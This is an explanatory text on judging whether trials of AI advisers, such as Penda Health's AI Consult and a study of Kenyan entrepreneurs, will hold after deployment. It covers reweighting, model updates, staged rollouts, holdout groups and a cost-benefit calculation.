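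The study reports that revenue rose too, and the pilot suggests the algorithm's prices were good on average. But adherence also rises when a manager stops using valuable local knowledge, which may cost the company money.

A trial could randomly assign managers to see the original screen, the screen with the revenue figure, or the screen with both the figure and the reference point. A full factorial design is impossible because the reference point is meaningless without the figure. The primary outcome should be revenue rather than adherence.

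Spillovers would be a problem among the managers of Zara's own stores, who all set prices at its headquarters in Spain and could see each other's screens. Franchise managers work separately, but they covered only 22 countries in 2010, and some franchise companies operated in more than one of them. With so few independent units, a one-season trial could detect only a large effect on revenue.

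## Judging whether a trial result will hold after deployment

Zara's 2008 pilot of a recommendation algorithm raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but two years later franchise managers were following fewer than half of the algorithm's recommendations. An AI adviser that did well in a pilot may do better or worse after a wider launch, because the people, the cases and the AI itself can change. External validity is how far a trial's result holds for other places, people, times and AI models.

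### From the pilot to the launch

Pilot sites have usually agreed to take part, and they may be better run or keener on AI than other sites. All 16 clinics in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult belong to one company, Penda Health. Agweyu and colleagues found that the tool's effect on treatment failure varied little between clinics, and the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16. The average odds ratio across clinics was 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 1.12.

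The range for a new clinic is wider, because that clinic may differ from the average. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of the average odds ratio is about 0.21 and the standard deviation between clinics is 0.22. Combining them gives √(0.21² + 0.22²), or about 0.30, so the odds ratio at a new clinic of the same kind could be anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 1.4. The odds ratio at a clinic outside Penda could fall outside even that range. Such a clinic might make more errors for the AI to correct, but its records might be too poor for the AI to find them.

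The users may also be unusual. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study of Kenyan entrepreneurs, reports that the trial recruited business owners through Facebook advertisements and required them to pass attention checks and complete three surveys over three months before it began. This process kept dropout very low, with 97% completing every later survey, but it also selected people who are comfortable online and patient with questionnaires. The median participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

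Trials often exclude some cases that the adviser will handle after deployment. Agweyu and colleagues screened 17,626 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. Most of the others did not meet the eligibility criteria. After deployment, the tool would check the notes of nearly every patient.

Support during a trial can raise the share of people who use the tool. The Kenyan entrepreneurs received regular reminders, and 275 of the 322 with the assistant (85%) used it at least once. If use fell to 50% when the reminders stopped, the average benefit of offering the tool would shrink in proportion, provided the people who stopped would have gained as much as the others. The software's design also affects use. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used Penda's first AI tool, which required them to press a button, in only about 60% of visits. The later version checked the record automatically.

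An organization can also provide more support than the trial did. David Holtz, who co-wrote the study of Kenyan entrepreneurs, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help people who lack the expertise to use AI advice well.

The most direct test of external validity is to repeat the trial elsewhere. The two child-protection trials come close to this. They tested risk scores on different decisions in two counties, and the scores seem to have helped in both. Few organizations will find two trials so similar to their own situation, so most have to predict the effect from a trial of somewhat different people.

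### Reweighting for a different mix of users

If a trial reports separate effects for different kinds of users, an organization can average them in the proportions it expects among its own. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant changed results by about +15% for strong performers and −10% for weak ones. If *s* is the share of strong performers, the average effect in per cent is

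15*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 25*s* − 10

If half the users are strong performers, the average is +2.5%. If 30% are, it is −2.5%, and the break-even share is 40%.

This calculation assumes that strong and weak performers in the new place would respond like their counterparts in the trial. "Strong" and "weak" must also mean the same thing in both places. Otis and colleagues split their sample at its median. An organization that split its own users at their median would always count half of them as strong and predict +2.5%. It should instead apply the trial's cutoff to its users.

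The assumption fails if the two populations differ in something else that changes the effect, such as how much cash the owners have. Otis and colleagues found no difference in the effect by gender or by earlier use of ChatGPT, which gives the assumption a little support. Reweighting also can't estimate the effect for kinds of people who were absent from the trial, such as managers of large companies.

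The predictions have wide margins of error. The 2024 paper's confidence interval for strong performers runs from slightly below zero to about double the estimate. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the average effect is −6% to +11% if half the users are strong performers, and −9% to +4% if 30% are. An organization with either mix therefore can't tell from the trial whether the assistant would help on average.

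An average of percentage changes can also hide what happens to total profit. Suppose a group has 30 strong businesses that each earn $200 a month and 70 weak ones that each earn $50. If the strong ones gain $30 each and the weak ones lose $5 each, total profit rises by $550, or almost 6%, but the average percentage change is −2.5% and most owners are worse off. A lender that wants its customers to earn more overall might accept this result, but a charity that wants to help struggling shopkeepers should not.

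### Why results age

The last patient joined the Penda trial in July 2025, the researchers submitted their paper that December, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. By then GPT-4o, the model the trial tested, was two years old. The Kenyan entrepreneurs used GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. Current models are far stronger than either.

Whether a stronger model produces a larger benefit depends on what limited the benefit before. In the Penda trial, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel considered most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. A better model could correct the few bad alerts, but getting clinicians to act on the good ones would probably help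 more.

Korom and colleagues found that errors fell, and OpenAI lists a capable model as one of three reasons. That is plausible, but the study did not compare models, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the model's ability.

It is hard to guess whether a better model would improve or worsen results for the Kenyan entrepreneurs. It might ask a struggling shopkeeper about the business before suggesting anything, and so avoid generic advice to cut prices, or it might give the same generic advice more convincingly.

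### The 1,000 cases with a more accurate AI

Suppose the AI in the earlier example improves from 85% to 95% accuracy, while the caseworker alone is still right 80% of the time.

| | Original AI | More accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 775 |
| Only the person right | 100 | 25 |
| Only the AI right | 150 | 175 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 25 |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 85% | 95% |
| Accuracy if the person accepts 60% of all corrections | 83% | 89% |
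| Accuracy if the person accepts 80% of good corrections and 20% of bad ones | 90% | 93.5% |
| Share of the second person's overrides that are right | 73% | 36% |

The better AI's advice helps both caseworkers more than the original AI's did, and careless deference lowers accuracy less. If the more selective caseworker grows careless and accepts 60% of bad corrections instead of 20%, accuracy falls by 4 points with the original AI but by only 1 point with the better one.

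Caseworkers, however, have to be much better at judging the AI's advice for overrides to be worth allowing. The selective caseworker used to beat the AI by 5 points and now does 1.5 points worse than the AI alone. This caseworker judges advice as well as before, but the AI is now right in 175 of the 200 cases where they disagree. If the caseworker still rejects 80% of the bad corrections, overriding improves on the AI alone only if the caseworker also rejects fewer than about 11% of the good ones. With the original AI, the limit was 53%. An organization that allowed overrides because of a trial with an older model should therefore test them again. Overrides may still be worth allowing if the 25 cases that only the person gets right are the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

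The table holds only if people treat a better AI's advice the same way, which they may not. It also covers only whether decisions are correct, and a further fall in errors might not measurably change outcomes for the people affected.

Spillovers could grow or shrink. If colleagues learn more from a better adviser, a trial that randomizes workers would understate its benefit by more. Better predictions could also move more places from one group to the other if cases compete for a fixed number of them.

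Skill loss might become more serious with a better AI, since people have less reason to practise when the AI is nearly always right. Even if the selective caseworker loses no skill, an outage would lower accuracy by 13.5 points with the better AI, versus 10 points with the original.

### From better tasks to better results for the firm

Improving one step may not improve what the organization achieves. If caseworkers decide 40 applications a week and the finance office can pay only 30, an AI that helps caseworkers decide 60 will not get help to more families. The city would also have to change how it makes payments.

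*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested whether firms gain when they learn where to reorganize work around AI. The experiment involved 515 startups in a three-month programme at the business school INSEAD. According to a summary by Buteau, every startup received about $25,000 in AI credits and tools, plus three hours of technical training a week.

The two groups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group covered ordinary subjects such as how to identify customers. The other 255 studied companies that had rebuilt their work around AI, including one that had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers.

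| Outcome | Workshops on reorganizing around AI, compared with ordinary workshops |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI that the startup found | +44% (2.7 more) |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | +18% (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | −39.5% |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Both groups had the same AI, so having AI does not explain the doubling of revenue. The experiment is good evidence that firms with identical tools can get very different results, and that a few hours of examples can change how they use them. It is less certain that AI was the reason revenue rose, because stories about fast-growing companies might also have taught the founders to sell better or made them more ambitious.

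Buteau also estimates that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. This estimate assumes that the workshops affected revenue only through the number of uses, and spreads the total effect across them. It is not separate evidence, since a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times gives roughly the same 1.9.

In this experiment, revenue rose far more than the number of tasks, so counting tasks would have understated the gain. People usually worry about the opposite, that gains on tasks won't reach the firm's accounts. However, revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, and a typical startup should expect much less than a doubling. Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* describes one startup that used AI to sort, check and price bids and went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks. Only about a third of the firms had any revenue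 at the start, so a handful of cases like this can raise the average substantially.

The fall in demand for capital was a fall in how much money founders intended to raise. They may change their minds when they need to hire, and ten weeks is too short to tell whether they will. The fall therefore doesn't prove the institute's further claim that AI lets firms grow without a proportional increase in resources.

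Startups can reorganize within days, but a hospital or a city agency is slowed by laws, old software and settled job descriptions. An organization running a pilot should record every change the pilot sites make to their work. If one office moved its payments in-house to keep up with the AI, its result may not carry over to offices that did not.

### Strategic decisions

The experiments in Kenya and at INSEAD measured revenue at small businesses and startups, whose owners make strategic decisions. There is much less evidence about strategic decisions in larger companies, such as which firm to buy. A company makes few such decisions, no two are alike, and the results take years to appear.

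Experiments tend to measure the quality of a written plan. *Beyond Black Boxes* reports an experiment in which 976 managers, recruited online, devised a business to reduce food waste in restaurants. One group had no AI, another had GPT-4o, and a third had Aristotle, a system of specialized AI assistants that guides users through a method of strategic reasoning. Two experts rated each plan from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used AI.

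The experts' ratings improved by 0.26 points more with GPT-4o than with no AI, while Aristotle made no difference on average. Both raised managers' confidence by a little over 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, so greater confidence was not evidence of a better plan.

Aristotle raised the ratings of plans by the 184 managers with at least ten years' experience by 0.42 points. These managers' confidence also rose by 0.39 points, more than the average rise across the whole sample, although the paper's abstract describes the gain as coming without inflated confidence. They may have been right to feel more confident, but nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment can't show whether the better-rated ones would have made more money.

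*Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (Camuffo and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial that comes closer to a real decision. At least 400 managers in medical technology and biotechnology will assess an acquisition by Biogen, using web search alone, GPT-5.4 or a version of Aristotle. The researchers last updated the registration in May 2026, the day before the trial was due to start, when there were no results. They cannot measure the deal's long-run success before the last quarter of 2028. They had planned to test an older model, o3-mini, and by 2028 GPT-5.4 will be out of date too.

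The trial will use the Brier score to measure the accuracy of managers' forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. A manager who gives a deal a 70% chance of success scores 0.09 if it succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. A manager who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

This measure is sound across many deals, but here everyone assesses the same one. If AI only makes managers more optimistic, as it did in the food-waste experiment, the groups with AI will look better if the deal succeeds and worse if it fails. Recruiting more managers would not help, because they would all be judged against the same outcome. The researchers will judge the deal on seven objectives, but these all concern one business and will probably be met or missed together. A company that wanted to know whether AI improves its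 acquisitions would learn more from having managers assess 50 past deals that the AI could not have learned about in training.

### Releasing the adviser in stages

An organization can rely less on other people's trials by testing the AI during its own launch. It should begin with what Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment, in which the AI makes recommendations that nobody sees. Past cases are the easiest place to start, but a language model's training data may include some of their outcomes, so the organization should use recent cases or records that were never public.

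Silent deployment on live cases shows whether the AI can handle missing information and how often it disagrees with staff. If they disagree on only 3% of yes-or-no decisions, the recommendations can directly change at most 3% of them, and a trial may not be worth running. Silent deployment can't show how people will respond to the advice.

The next step is to fix the decision rule before anyone sees results. The city might commit to launching its adviser if the expected value of the evictions prevented exceeds the cost, and if the confidence interval rules out more than one additional eviction per 1,000 applicants. The city should also decide in advance when it will look at the data. If it checks after each of five equal stages and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, it will find an effect about 14% of the time even when there is none, so early checks need a stricter threshold.

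The city can then randomize the order in which offices get the adviser. With 20 offices, it could start the adviser in five in January, five in March and five in May, and leave the last five without it for the rest of the year. Comparing offices in the same month removes the effect of the season. In May, the city can also compare new users with those who have had four months of practice. To measure skill loss, it would have to switch the adviser off again in some offices, as in the stepped double wedge design.

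The last five offices are a holdout, a randomly chosen group kept without the adviser after launch so that its effect can still be measured. A small holdout delays the benefit for fewer people but gives a less precise answer. For a total of *N* independent cases, of which a share *h* is in the holdout, the standard error is proportional to

1 / √(*N* × *h* × (1 − *h*))

A 10% holdout needs about 2.8 times as many cases in total as an equal split to reach the same precision. Rotating people through the holdout would share the burden of working without the adviser more fairly, but people who have just lost the adviser may decide differently from people who never had it.

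Finally, the organization should retest when the AI changes. If the supplier updates it during a trial, the result is an average for two different advisers. The organization should ask the supplier for notice of updates and record their dates. Before switching, it can run the old and new versions in the background on the same cases. If they give mostly the same recommendations and similar explanations, a brief check may be enough. Otherwise, it should randomize staff between the two versions for a while. If the supplier withdraws the old version before then, the only fair comparison left is with the holdout group.

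### A decision with costs and an uncertain effect

Suppose a group of clinics like Penda's treats 100,000 patients a year and is deciding whether to adopt AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 13 prevented to 1 added. The language model cost $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000, and median consultations took 11 minutes with or without the tool. Assume that training, maintenance and monitoring cost another $100 per 1,000 patients, and that an average treatment failure causes $50 of harm. These last two figures are invented.

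| Per 1,000 patients | Best estimate | Favourable end of the interval | Unfavourable end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures prevented | 5 | 13 | −1 |
| Value of failures prevented | $250 | $650 | −$50 |
| Cost | $140 | $140 | $140 |
| Net benefit | $110 | $510 | −$190 |

The expected net benefit is $11,000 a year, although the effect on patients is not statistically significant. The clinics need to know which choice is better on average, whereas a significance test addresses whether the tool might have no effect. The tool pays for itself if it prevents at least 2.8 failures per 1,000 patients. The chance of that is about three in four, by a rough calculation from the interval.

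That figure depends on the trial's estimate being right, but the benefit appears only after adjustment. A manager who doubts the adjustment, or expects less benefit outside Penda, might halve the estimate. The tool would then prevent 2.5 failures per 1,000, worth $125, for a net loss of $15. A newer model might do better, but the manager can't estimate from the trial by how much.

Since the decision is close and reversible, the clinics could adopt the tool for only some of their clinicians at first. If the best estimate is right, leaving 10% of patients without it would cost only $1,100 a year in lost benefit. But if Bilal Mateen's figure of 139,000 patients, reported by Michigan Public, assumes two equal groups, a 10% holdout would take almost four years to give an answer, compared with about 17 months for an equal split. The AI would probably change several times in four years, so the clinics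 should start with an equal split and also track outcomes that are more common than treatment failure, such as blood pressure after six months.
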